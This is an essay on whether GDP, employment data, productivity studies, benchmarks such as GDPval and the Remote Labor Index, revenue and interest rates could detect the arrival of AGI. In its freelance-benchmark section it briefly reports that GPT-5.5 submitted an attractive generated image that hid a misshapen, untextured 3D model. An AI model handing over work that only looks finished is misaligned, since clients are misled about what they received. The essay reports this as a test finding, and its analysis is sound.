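Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects growth to stay at about 2%. In October 2025 he told Patel that he had looked for the effects of AI, computers and mobile phones in the GDP figures and could not find any. The first iPhone had no App Store, and its effects were spread over so many years that they did not visibly change the growth rate. Karpathy expects AI to spread in the same way. He also sees nothing new in AI that helps build better AI, because engineers have used compilers, code editors and search engines to build better tools for decades.

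On this view, each new technology replaces the last one as a source of growth, and without new technologies growth would fall below 2%. This is the strongest argument for expecting growth to stay at 2% with AGI. It would make GDP useless as a test, because growth of 2% would be equally likely with AGI or with a merely useful successor to the smartphone.

Patel objected that AGI would be different from the iPhone because it would be "labor itself", as if billions of people had joined the economy. Karpathy replied that computers had also taken over human work without changing the growth rate. Patel then pointed to the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose from about 0.2% a year to 2% without any single decisive invention. He also mentioned Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which grew by more than 10% a year for decades. Those cities show that an economy can put a large supply of labour to use quickly,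 but they were catching up with richer places and could copy existing technology. Karpathy was suspicious of the early historical data but said he was willing to be convinced.

Karpathy's forecast depends partly on how much work he thinks AI could take over. He defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, but notes that people now usually leave out physical work. He guesses that the remaining knowledge work, which someone could do from home, is 10–20% of the economy. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, estimates that share at about 75%, based on a rough guess that 60% of tasks are knowledge work and that these tasks are worth twice as much as others.

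If workers stay in their jobs, the earlier bottleneck formula implies that unlimited knowledge work would raise output by 11–25% using Karpathy's figure for knowledge work's share of the economy, and fourfold using Mowshowitz's. Even the 11–25% increase would add one to two percentage points a year to growth if it took a decade. It would be hard to see in the statistics only if it took about 30 years, so Karpathy's forecast depends on slow adoption as well as on knowledge work being a small share of the economy.

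Mowshowitz accuses Karpathy, with some justification, of denying the premise of AGI. When Patel suggested that AGI could keep producing inventions like the self-driving car and the internet, Karpathy answered that AI would do some things and fail at others. A system that fails at important tasks does not meet Karpathy's own definition of AGI, though his answer may be a good forecast of AI in the 2030s.

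The economist Tyler Cowen expects a slow take-off for a different reason. He points out that IQ is only loosely correlated with wages, which suggests that extra intelligence is worth less than many AI researchers assume. Cunningham replies that his own calculation adds workers without making any of them smarter. That answers Cowen's objection, but Cunningham is also conceding that growth depends on how many AGIs there are. Cowen's point still applies to anyone who expects a few brilliant systems to transform the economy by themselves.

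When he worked at OpenAI, Cunningham used to argue that cheaper online labour might not change much, because companies can already hire people over the internet but outsource only a small part of their work this way. He now attributes the small amount of outsourcing to the quality of the labour on offer, since many people do highly paid jobs entirely online.

### Why the forecasts differ so much

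Forecasters disagree partly because they use "AGI" to mean different systems. Cunningham's AGI can do every physical task through a robot, Anthropic's scenarios include no advanced robots, and Karpathy describes a system that still fails at many jobs. A forecast of 3% growth for one of these systems does not contradict a forecast of 60% for another.

Different definitions of AGI cannot explain the economists' moderate growth forecasts, because the survey's rapid scenario is close to what Cunningham means by AGI. He finds their answers hard to understand, especially since AI would have had almost 20 more years to improve after 2030. Some people told him that the economists were averaging a boom and a disaster. He replies that they would then have given much wider ranges, with lower pessimistic forecasts in the rapid scenario. Instead, the typical economist's pessimistic forecast for 2025–2029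 was slightly higher with rapid progress (1.2%) than overall (1.0%).

The economists' best defence is that the scenario requires the AI to cost no more than a professional's salary, but not to cost less. A firm that replaces a $60,000 bookkeeper with a $60,000 AI saves nothing. The economy gains only if it can run many more AIs than it could hire people, and each AI uses $60,000 of chips and electricity a year. If computing power stayed that expensive, growth of 3.5% would be quite reasonable. That forecast is much harder to defend for 2045–2049, after 15 more years in which those AI researchers could have been making AI cheaper.

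Some participants may also not have taken the scenario literally. Two surveys of the American public suggest this could easily happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked about growth directly, and the public's median forecast was 2.4% a year up to 2030. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues instead asked 10,980 adults about the separate inputs to their model, such as which tasks AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. According to Anthropic, the typical answers imply that GDP in 2030 will be about 10% higher than it would be without AI, which means growth well above 2.4% by then. The surveys were months apart and asked different people, but the contrast suggests that many people who expect powerful AI do not work out what it would mean for growth.

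Sceptics can reply that building a forecast from its parts is no more reliable. Modellers decide how the parts fit together, and any obstacle they leave out has no effect on the forecast. A direct forecast based on past growth at least allows for obstacles that nobody has thought of, and US growth has stayed close to its usual rate over the past century despite many impressive technologies. The public's estimates of the parts are also unreliable. About 30% expect AI to save no time on tasks that suit it, while 49% expect it to cut the time by at least half.

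Cunningham calculates that the economists expect rapid progress to add about 1.5 points a year to growth compared with slow progress. Over 20 years, that would make output about 35% higher. If capital and technology are otherwise unchanged, the labour formula implies that this increase would take 56% more labour, or about 96 million AGIs in the United States. Cunningham starts with 100 million in 2030 and doubles the number every year. The economists' forecast therefore implies that AI will do no more work in 2050 than Cunningham expects it to be able to do in 2030. They could be right if each AGI needs far more than one chip, or if firms leave most of the available AGIs idle. Forecasters could make their disagreement clearer by stating how many workers' worth of AI they expect the economy to use in a given year, and at what cost.

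## What do the statistics of 2025 and 2026 show, and would they register AGI?

So far, economists have found more effects of AI the closer they have looked at the people who use it most. They find almost no clear effect on national productivity and small gains within firms. They disagree about whether AI has reduced employment among young workers. Among programmers, they find a very large increase in code written and a much smaller increase in software released.

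### National productivity

US productivity has grown faster in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement began before generative AI had spread, so AI is unlikely to have started it. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, and think most of the change in the labour market is yet to come.

One would expect a small effect given how much people use AI. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which American workers said AI saved them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their working hours. If they had spent all of that time on equally productive work, output per hour would be at most about 2% higher. Spread over the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, that is about 0.6 percentage points a year. The true gain is probably smaller, because people may overestimate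 the time they save and don't spend all of it on more work. Ordinary variation in productivity growth could easily hide a gain of this size.

### What executives report

Executives can see changes in their own firms that are too small to affect national totals. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Most of their firms used AI, but 89% of the executives said it had not affected productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. The average productivity gain was 0.29% over the three years, or about 0.1% a year.

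The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and the Americans among them expected 2.25%. They also expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7%. These executives have a good record of forecasting their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead, but that is easier than forecasting the effect of a new technology. Even if they are right, the American gain would be about 0.75% a year, far too little to suggest AGI.

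The survey could miss very large gains at a few firms. Executives chose from five broad answers, and the researchers counted every gain above 5% as 7.5%. If one firm in a hundred had doubled its productivity, the true average would rise by one percentage point, but the survey would record less than a tenth of a point. The survey also left out firms that do not exist yet. If AI's largest effect were to help new companies take customers from old ones, executives at the old companies could truthfully report that AI had not raised their productivity.

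Executives may also notice improvements before they can measure them. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that US executives reported positive effects from AI, but measured gains lagged behind perceived ones. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, not lower costs. The executives might be too optimistic, or sales might take time to reflect a better product.

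### Have young workers lost jobs?

The strongest evidence of job losses comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025.

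Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing the ones they already employed. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. It remains when the researchers exclude technology firms or account for remote work and higher interest rates.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline. The gap shrinks when they control for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Some of the trends also began before ChatGPT. Meng and Chen note that similar relative declines followed the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. However, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that exposed employment fell among both younger and older workers after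 those recessions, which does not seem to be happening now.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Denmark, where researchers can check which workplaces have adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accounting, teaching and software development. Two years after ChatGPT's release, earnings and hours had changed no differently for chatbot users than for non-users. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%.

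Young Danes' employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged employees to use chatbots than at those that did not. If employers were hiring fewer young people because AI was doing the work, the decline should have been larger where they had adopted it.

This is good evidence against the simplest explanation of the Danish decline, but the records end in December 2024, so they don't cover the effects of the more capable AI agents that firms have used since. The comparison could also miss effects that spread beyond the firms that adopt AI. For example, a publisher that discourages chatbots might stop hiring junior translators because an outside agency now uses AI to translate more cheaply. The survey would count the publisher as a non-adopter even though AI had affected its hiring.

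Norwegian records also show little sign that AI has reduced employment. Hernæs found that employment had grown since October 2022 by 0.1% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.3% in the least exposed. For young workers, the estimated relative decline was close to zero, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real decline.

Failing to find job losses doesn't show that there were none. Meng and Chen calculate how large a loss could go undetected in the American data. In the surveys they use, an hour of work with AI saves about 0.36 hours. If employers cut jobs by the full amount of time saved, an occupation that used AI for 10% of its hours would lose about 3.6% of its jobs. One of the main comparisons that found no effect has a margin of error that allows for a loss of about 3.9%, so it cannot rule out that employers cut jobs by the full amount. This result depends on assumptions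 about which occupations use AI most, and the researchers chose some of those assumptions after seeing the data.

The American payroll data also conflict with one prediction of the DeepMind model of human and AI teams, that pay falls before employment does. Among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI, employment has fallen without a similar change in base pay. Employers may find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to offer a lower salary, in which case wages would be a poor early warning of AGI.

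### More code, but how much more software?

If AI were about to transform the economy, software would be a natural place to see it first. AI is very good at programming, programmers adopted it early, and they keep detailed records of what they produce.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they began using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

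The additional pull requests were larger than before, so the developers did not reach the target merely by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Working more days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, so quality did not obviously fall. However, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

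This doubling happened at a company that He and colleagues regard as close to a best case, because it paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged people to experiment. Even there, developers gained very little when they worked on older code, which is what programmers at many banks and government offices mostly work on. A pull request is also several steps away from something a customer would pay for.

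In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several of these steps among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been equally active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated output of developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone.

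| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Most of the increase disappears between writing the code and releasing the software. People still have to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare each release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next step. This is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy, and well below the 0.5 in Anthropic's scenarios. At 0.25, the simple bottleneck formula implies that unlimited free code would raise output by only 26%, if writing code were half the cost of making software and programmers stayed in their current roles.

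The number of new apps has risen in most of the four app marketplaces the researchers studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. A larger share of new apps also fail to attract even a modest audience. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover the good ones. The researchers could not observe software that companies write for their own use, where a gain might look quite different.

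These results help explain why a large change in programming could leave GDP almost unchanged. Software is about 2% of US GDP. If AI increased the output of useful software by 30%, in line with the increase in releases, GDP would rise by about 0.6%. If it increased output by 180%, in line with the increase in commits, GDP would rise by about 3.6%. If people used no more software than before, the gain could be close to zero. An estimate of AI's economic effect based on the code it writes would therefore be much larger than one based on the software people use.

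### What GDP leaves out

The Nobel laureate Michael Spence thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in statistics, as Khanna (2026) reports in *Now you see it, now you don't*. GDP was designed to add up what people buy and sell, and AI could make people much better off without making them spend more.

Free services are the simplest example. Suppose a family pays an adviser $300 a year to prepare its taxes, then switches to a free chatbot that does the job equally well. The family spends the $300 on restaurant meals, and the adviser finds another job that pays the same. The family now has both its tax return and the meals, but GDP includes only the meals, as it once included the adviser's fee. GDP also includes the output of the adviser's new job, so the statistics capture some of the benefit.

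Better quality can also go unrecorded, as with the bakery's accounting software. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. If statisticians treat the whole increase as inflation, they will record no extra output from those features.

New products are even harder to measure because they have no earlier price for comparison. Statisticians can include a new drug in their price indexes only once people are buying it. They can then record any later fall in its price, but not the benefit of having the drug for the first time. A patient who would have paid $10,000 for it and gets it for $100 adds only $100 to GDP. The economist Philip Trammell has cited new products as a reason GDP may be a poor guide to what AI can do. If AI mainly gives people things they could not previously buy at any price, much of its value will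 not appear in GDP.

Even for existing products, the size of the gain depends on which prices statisticians use. Suppose people spend half their money on software and half on haircuts. AI then multiplies the output of software by 100 and cuts its price by 99%, so spending on each stays the same. Measured at the old prices, total output is about 50 times as large as before. At the new prices, it is about twice as large. US statisticians take the geometric mean of the two results, which here makes output about ten times as large.

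If people spent a smaller share of their income on software as it got cheaper, further progress would add less to GDP. Once software was only 1% of spending, doubling its output again would raise GDP by less than 1%. GDP can therefore grow smoothly while a technology improves very quickly. This may be reasonable, because more software may be worth very little to people who already have plenty. Using the old prices forever would be misleading, because if an AI wrote a thousand reports that nobody read, statisticians would value each one at what a consultant used to charge.

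When a bank writes software for its own use, statisticians value it mainly by what it cost to produce, as they do with in-house research. If the bank's programmers use AI to write twice as much useful software for the same pay, the recorded investment barely changes. The benefit appears in the statistics only if the software later helps the bank serve more customers or cut its costs.

### Could these gaps hide AGI?

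These gaps could easily hide the effects of today's AI, but they probably couldn't hide AGI transforming the economy. As with the J-curve, hiding a year of 10% growth would take about $3 trillion of additional unrecorded benefits, or roughly $11,000 for every American adult. Free tax advice and better software are unlikely to be worth that much. Medical advances might be, because people value a longer life very highly. If AGI cured several common cancers but did little other work, Spence could be right that an enormous improvement would hardly affect GDP.

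The history of the internet suggests that a technology can raise measured productivity even when large benefits go unrecorded. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites research that found large gains to consumers from online shopping and good home internet access. He also points out that the United States was in a productivity boom driven by information technology when the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more than the fax machine. Official figures recorded that boom, although they did not include all of the internet's benefits.

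Whether the statistics would register AGI therefore depends mostly on how people use it. If AGI did a tenth of the country's work, and the people it replaced found equally productive jobs, output would rise by about 10%. Payroll records might show the disruption within months, and GDP would probably show the gain within a year or two. But if the same AGI spent its first two years in a laboratory designing its successor, GDP would show only the cost of the laboratory's staff and equipment.

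### When GDP rises for the wrong reason

Data centre spending raises GDP whether or not the AI works, and an early calculation made the effect look very large. Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software, about 4% of GDP, accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Without it, growth would have been 0.1% a year, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half of 2025*. Many people took this to mean that AI was keeping the economy out of recession.

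Furman warned at the time that the calculation did not show what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About three quarters of it went on imports, so his later estimate of the boom's effect on GDP is only about 0.3%.

Some of the spending also replaces other activity. The boom increases demand in an economy already close to full employment, so the Federal Reserve keeps interest rates higher, which discourages homebuilding. Furman finds that private investment other than in data centres and computing equipment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–2024 to 16.1%. Spending on factory construction fell 22% in the past year after adjusting for costs. AI did not cause all of these declines, but they show why subtracting one fast-growing industry from GDP gives a misleading picture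 of the economy without it.

A test based on world GDP, such as Nadella's, would count spending on AI equipment even when the equipment is imported. A server that an American company buys from Taiwan adds to Taiwan's production, though not to that of the US. The additional American spending is worth roughly 0.4% of world output, before allowing for anything it displaces. That is enough to affect an ordinary year's growth, but far less than Nadella's 10%.

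The false signal may get stronger. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects that American investment in data centres and their power supply will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That would be a larger share of the economy than the country's canal, railway, electrification, motorway or telecommunications booms. But investment adds to growth only while investment itself is rising. If it rose to 3.6% of GDP and stayed there, it would stop adding to growth, even though companies would still be building data centres on a huge scale.

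Investors would not spend so much unless they expected AI to be valuable, so the boom is some evidence about its future. But investors may be wrong, so a growth-based test of AI should count growth from using the data centres rather than building them.

### Why both sides find support in the same figures

The economy was quiet in 2025 and 2026, meaning that AI had no clear effect on national productivity or total employment. How much that should change a forecast of AGI depends on how likely a quiet economy would be if AGI were near. Suppose Ana and Ben each start out thinking there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive within five years. They agree that if AGI is more than five years away, there is a 95% chance that the economy would be quiet now.

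They disagree about what to expect if AGI is near. Ana thinks firms adopt technology slowly and that people remain bottlenecks until AI can do nearly everything. She puts the chance of a quiet economy at 70%. Ben thinks that an AI only a few years from AGI would already be doing a great deal of paid work, so he puts it at 20%. After seeing the figures, each can calculate a new probability that AGI is near:

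Ana: (0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 42%

Ben: (0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 17%

Better GDP data would not resolve the disagreement between Ana and Ben, because they already agree that the economy has not changed much. Kokotajlo's argument about delays supports a figure like Ana's, and Patel's argument from spending supports one like Ben's.

Ana can point to how little people use AI at work. If it saves them only about 2% of their hours, it could not have had a dramatic effect on GDP, however close its developers were to AGI. Ben can reply that the low use itself needs explaining, since people would use an almost-human AI for much more of their work. Both arguments are reasonable, but they are about adoption. Once Ana and Ben know how much work people do with AI and how much time it saves them, they can learn little more from GDP about how close AGI is.

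The dates of the evidence favour Ana a little. The Danish records end in 2024, the executives answered by January 2026, and the American payroll data stop in June, so none covers the models METR tested in November 2026. If AI has recently become much more capable, the economy of early 2026 is a better guide to older models than to current ones. Ben should therefore be less confident that an AI close to AGI would already have shown up in these figures.

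A second quiet year might count for less than the first. If it were completely new evidence, Ana's estimate would fall from 42% to 35%. But if she thinks firms need ten years to reorganise, she already expected the second year to look much like the first, so her estimate should barely change until the ten years are nearly over.

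## Would narrower economic measures make a better test?

Ana and Ben can learn little more from GDP, but several measures fall between it and laboratory tests. They could look at how experts rate an AI's work against a professional's, how agents perform when employers try them out, what customers pay for them, and how investors value the companies that make them. Any of these could change well before GDP does. The most useful measure for Ana and Ben would soon give clearly different results depending on whether AGI is near.

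### Tests on office work

OpenAI designed *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to measure how useful AI could be without waiting for firms to adopt it. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total pay. People in these 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a customer.

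A task takes an expert seven hours on average. To score a model, other experts in the same occupation compare its work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie. The score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties, so a model exactly as good as the experts would score a little over 50%. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the record had reached 74% by February 2026. That spring, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported a score of 84.9% for the new model.

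A score of 84.9% doesn't mean the model could do 85% of the job. Each prompt contains all the information the task needs, and the model gets no feedback along the way. The test leaves out work that depends on talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or knowing things that nobody has written down. Also, if a job required ten such deliverables in a row, and each had an independent 84.9% chance of being good enough, all ten would be good enough only 19% of the time.

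The same model could still save an expert a lot of time. Suppose checking its work takes an hour, and the expert redoes the whole seven-hour task whenever the result isn't good enough. The average time per task then falls to 4.7 hours at the launch score and 2.1 hours at GPT-5.5's score. Brand and Burnham likewise expect progress on such tests to make AI more useful as an assistant, and workers to spend more of their day planning, delegating and checking.

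GDPval scores rose early, but they have little room left to rise. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* avoids this ceiling by comparing models with one another. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866, and the next two models were within ten points, well inside the margin of error. The ratings include no human professionals, so they don't measure how far the models are ahead of or behind people.

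The latest models also complicate the idea that usefulness at work rises with other abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and reported that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of a research mathematics test, up from 83% for its predecessor (*GPT-6 Astra*). But Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Astra about 45 points lower than that predecessor on an earlier version of its GDPval test, which means judges would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for the older model, so it may have rated lower because it did less work on each task. OpenAI's tables for Astra omit GDPval and include a different test of agents, Agents' Last Exam, on which Astra scored 59.3%.

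### Tests on whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, initially made AI look much less capable. The researchers bought most of its 240 projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, who supplied the brief, the input files and the finished work. The projects include product designs, architectural plans, videos, music and data analysis. They took the freelancers 29 hours on average and cost a mean of $633 and a median of $200. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

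At launch, the best agent succeeded on six of the projects (2.5%), worth $1,720 out of about $144,000.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tasks come from | Experts devised them | Mostly past freelance jobs |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch, autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
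| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The last row is the most striking because it compares the same model on both tests. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that success rates on the index do not fall as projects take people longer, although Brand and Burnham offered the longer projects as one reason for the low scores. Models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly. METR's time horizons, which assume that longer tasks are harder, would therefore be a poor guide to this kind of work.

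The type of work explains more of the gap. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, whereas a freelance designer has to produce something that looks or sounds right, which models are bad at checking. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures, so a client who opened the file would have rejected it.

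The early tests may also have understated what the agents could do. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had only an hour per project and little of the software a designer would use. By July 2026 the testers allowed up to 24 hours, supplied more than 30 professional applications and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. Claude Fable 5 then completed 15.8% of the projects, the highest score on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard that month. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that an earlier figure of 16.1% covered only 218 of the 240 projects and would have fallen to 14.6% if the AI had failed the other 22.

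The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% took about nine months. If the odds of success kept growing at the same rate, the score would reach about 58% in spring 2027 and 91% at the start of 2028. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and some of the rise came from the better setup, which the testers can't improve as much again. But Ben can check the extrapolation within a year or so.

The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If it always spent the full amount, a client who tried it on every project would pay about $950 for each acceptable result, not counting the cost of checking the work. That is more than the freelancers' average price. The true figure is lower because the testers set the limit so that few projects would reach it. Still, the AI would be a clear bargain only for clients who could predict which projects it could do.

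The index could mislead in either direction. It gives a lot of weight to multimedia work, which models do poorly, so a bookkeeping firm would learn more from GDPval. But it excludes projects that require teamwork or conversations with the client, so even a perfect score would leave much remote work untested. Automated scoring would add another error. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge that had agreed with people about older models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human evaluators did.

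The real freelance market provides a partial check. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting as people use more AI, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Clients are therefore paying people to work with AI as well as replacing them with it. Both companies would benefit from that conclusion. A test on a fixed set of old projects can't detect new kinds of work.

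### Does AI make skilled workers faster?

At most firms, people use AI as a helper, so researchers also need to measure how much it helps. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

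The developers expected AI to reduce the time they spent on tasks by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. AI actually increased their time by 19%.

This casts doubt on much of the other economic evidence, because many estimates of AI's effect on productivity rely on workers' own reports of time saved, including the surveys that Meng and Chen used. If other workers misjudge their speed as badly as these developers did, the true gain could be much smaller than reported, or even negative. But the sixteen developers were not typical, because they knew their code unusually well, and an office worker writing a routine report may judge the time more accurately.

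In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, developers who returned from the first experiment seemed to finish tasks 18% faster with AI, but the margin of error ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. Many developers refused to take part, or held back some tasks, because they did not want to risk having to work without AI. As a result, the experiment probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most. The developers' refusal is only limited evidence that the tools had improved, because the first group had also been sure that AI was saving them time.

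Trials like these can detect an improvement as soon as workers have access to a new model, long before it affects a company's accounts. Large increases in the amount of code that programmers produce also suggest that the original slowdown did not last. But a trial that measures how much AI helps workers could understate the abilities of an AI that works best on its own, and as AI improves, researchers may struggle to find people willing to work without it for comparison.

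### Hiring a machine

An employer cares whether a worker can do the whole job. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a founding researcher of AI, suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs would have to perform the jobs people ordinarily do. The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes Nilsson's proposal to measure progress by the fraction of jobs machines could do. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes the employment test as more demanding than requiring a robot to earn a university degree.

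Nilsson's fraction is the share of jobs that machines can do, whether or not they hold them, so slow adoption need not affect it. But somebody has to decide whether a machine's work is acceptable. In Benjamin Mann's economic Turing test, an employer who doesn't know that the agent is a machine decides after a trial of perhaps one to three months. An employer can notice things that GDPval can't measure, such as whether the agent asks sensible questions, remembers corrections and gets better at the job.

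Mann's threshold for transformative AI is half of all jobs, weighted by pay. An AI that passed in all 44 GDPval occupations would cover less than a third of the roughly $10.5 trillion Americans earn in wages each year. To reach half, it would have to do many jobs that involve physical work or dealing with people in person.

The weaknesses of the test are mostly practical. A short trial can easily miss a rare disaster. An agent that makes one ruinous mistake every two years on average has about an 88% chance of getting through a three-month trial without one. The agent's speed might also reveal that it is a machine, and deceiving an employer about who is doing the work raises legal problems. An employer could agree in advance that some applicants might be machines, but would then watch all of them more suspiciously. A mediocre agent might also keep a job if it cost almost nothing, so researchers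 could set its pay at the normal salary and measure its running costs separately.

*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a shorter version. A judge designs several days of computer-based work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, and the AI has to do as well as a skilled person. This would avoid the deception and could test learning on the job, the ability that Patel thinks models most lack. It would still miss mistakes that appear only at the end of the financial year.

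### What customers pay

Revenue should rise once customers find uses for AI, which can happen before productivity improves. By spring 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue (usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion within months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*. OpenAI had expected to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025, so the two companies' combined revenue was probably at least $50 billion a year.

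Patel, arguing from spending, compares such figures with knowledge workers' pay. If that pay is $30 trillion a year, $50 billion in revenue is one six-hundredth of it. If revenue tripled every year, it would reach a tenth of that pay in just under four years. The growth rate is therefore more informative than the current gap, although one measured over a few months can change quickly.

Revenue can fall while AI does more work. If competition cuts the price of an AI-prepared set of monthly accounts from $50 to $5 and four times as many firms buy it, the sellers' revenue drops by 60%.

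Trial spending can inflate total AI revenue, since firms may let most of their subscriptions lapse. Start-ups can inflate it too. If a start-up spends $10 million of its investors' money on AI and sells the resulting service for $4 million, it and its AI supplier report $14 million of revenue between them, but the final customers paid only $4 million.

Some of these problems would be easier to spot if AI companies published how much customers who joined a year ago are spending now. If those customers were still increasing their spending, the growth would be hard to attribute to experiments. Publishing both the amount of work sold and its price would help distinguish falling demand from falling prices.

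### What investors expect

Share and bond prices could move earlier than revenue, because they depend on what investors expect. This was part of why Kokotajlo conceded that company value was a better proxy than GDP. But a share price combines the chance of success with the size of the reward. A company worth $1 trillion might be a solid software business, or it might have a 5% chance of becoming worth $20 trillion and otherwise be worthless. Investors could therefore agree on the price while disagreeing completely about AGI. They might also expect AGI soon but still pay little for the company if they thought competitors would drive down its profits or a government would take it over.

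A test based on interest rates doesn't require picking the winning company. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that the prospect of transformative AI should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation) whether people expect it to go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher rates to persuade people to lend.

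In a simple version of the theory, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the expected growth of their consumption plus the yearly risk of extinction. With 1% for impatience, 2% growth and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. Raising growth to 10% would raise the rate to 11%. With 2% growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction, the rate would be 8%.

In their original essay, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. Someone who trusts markets should prefer the first explanation, while someone who expects AGI soon could accept the second and borrow at the low rates.

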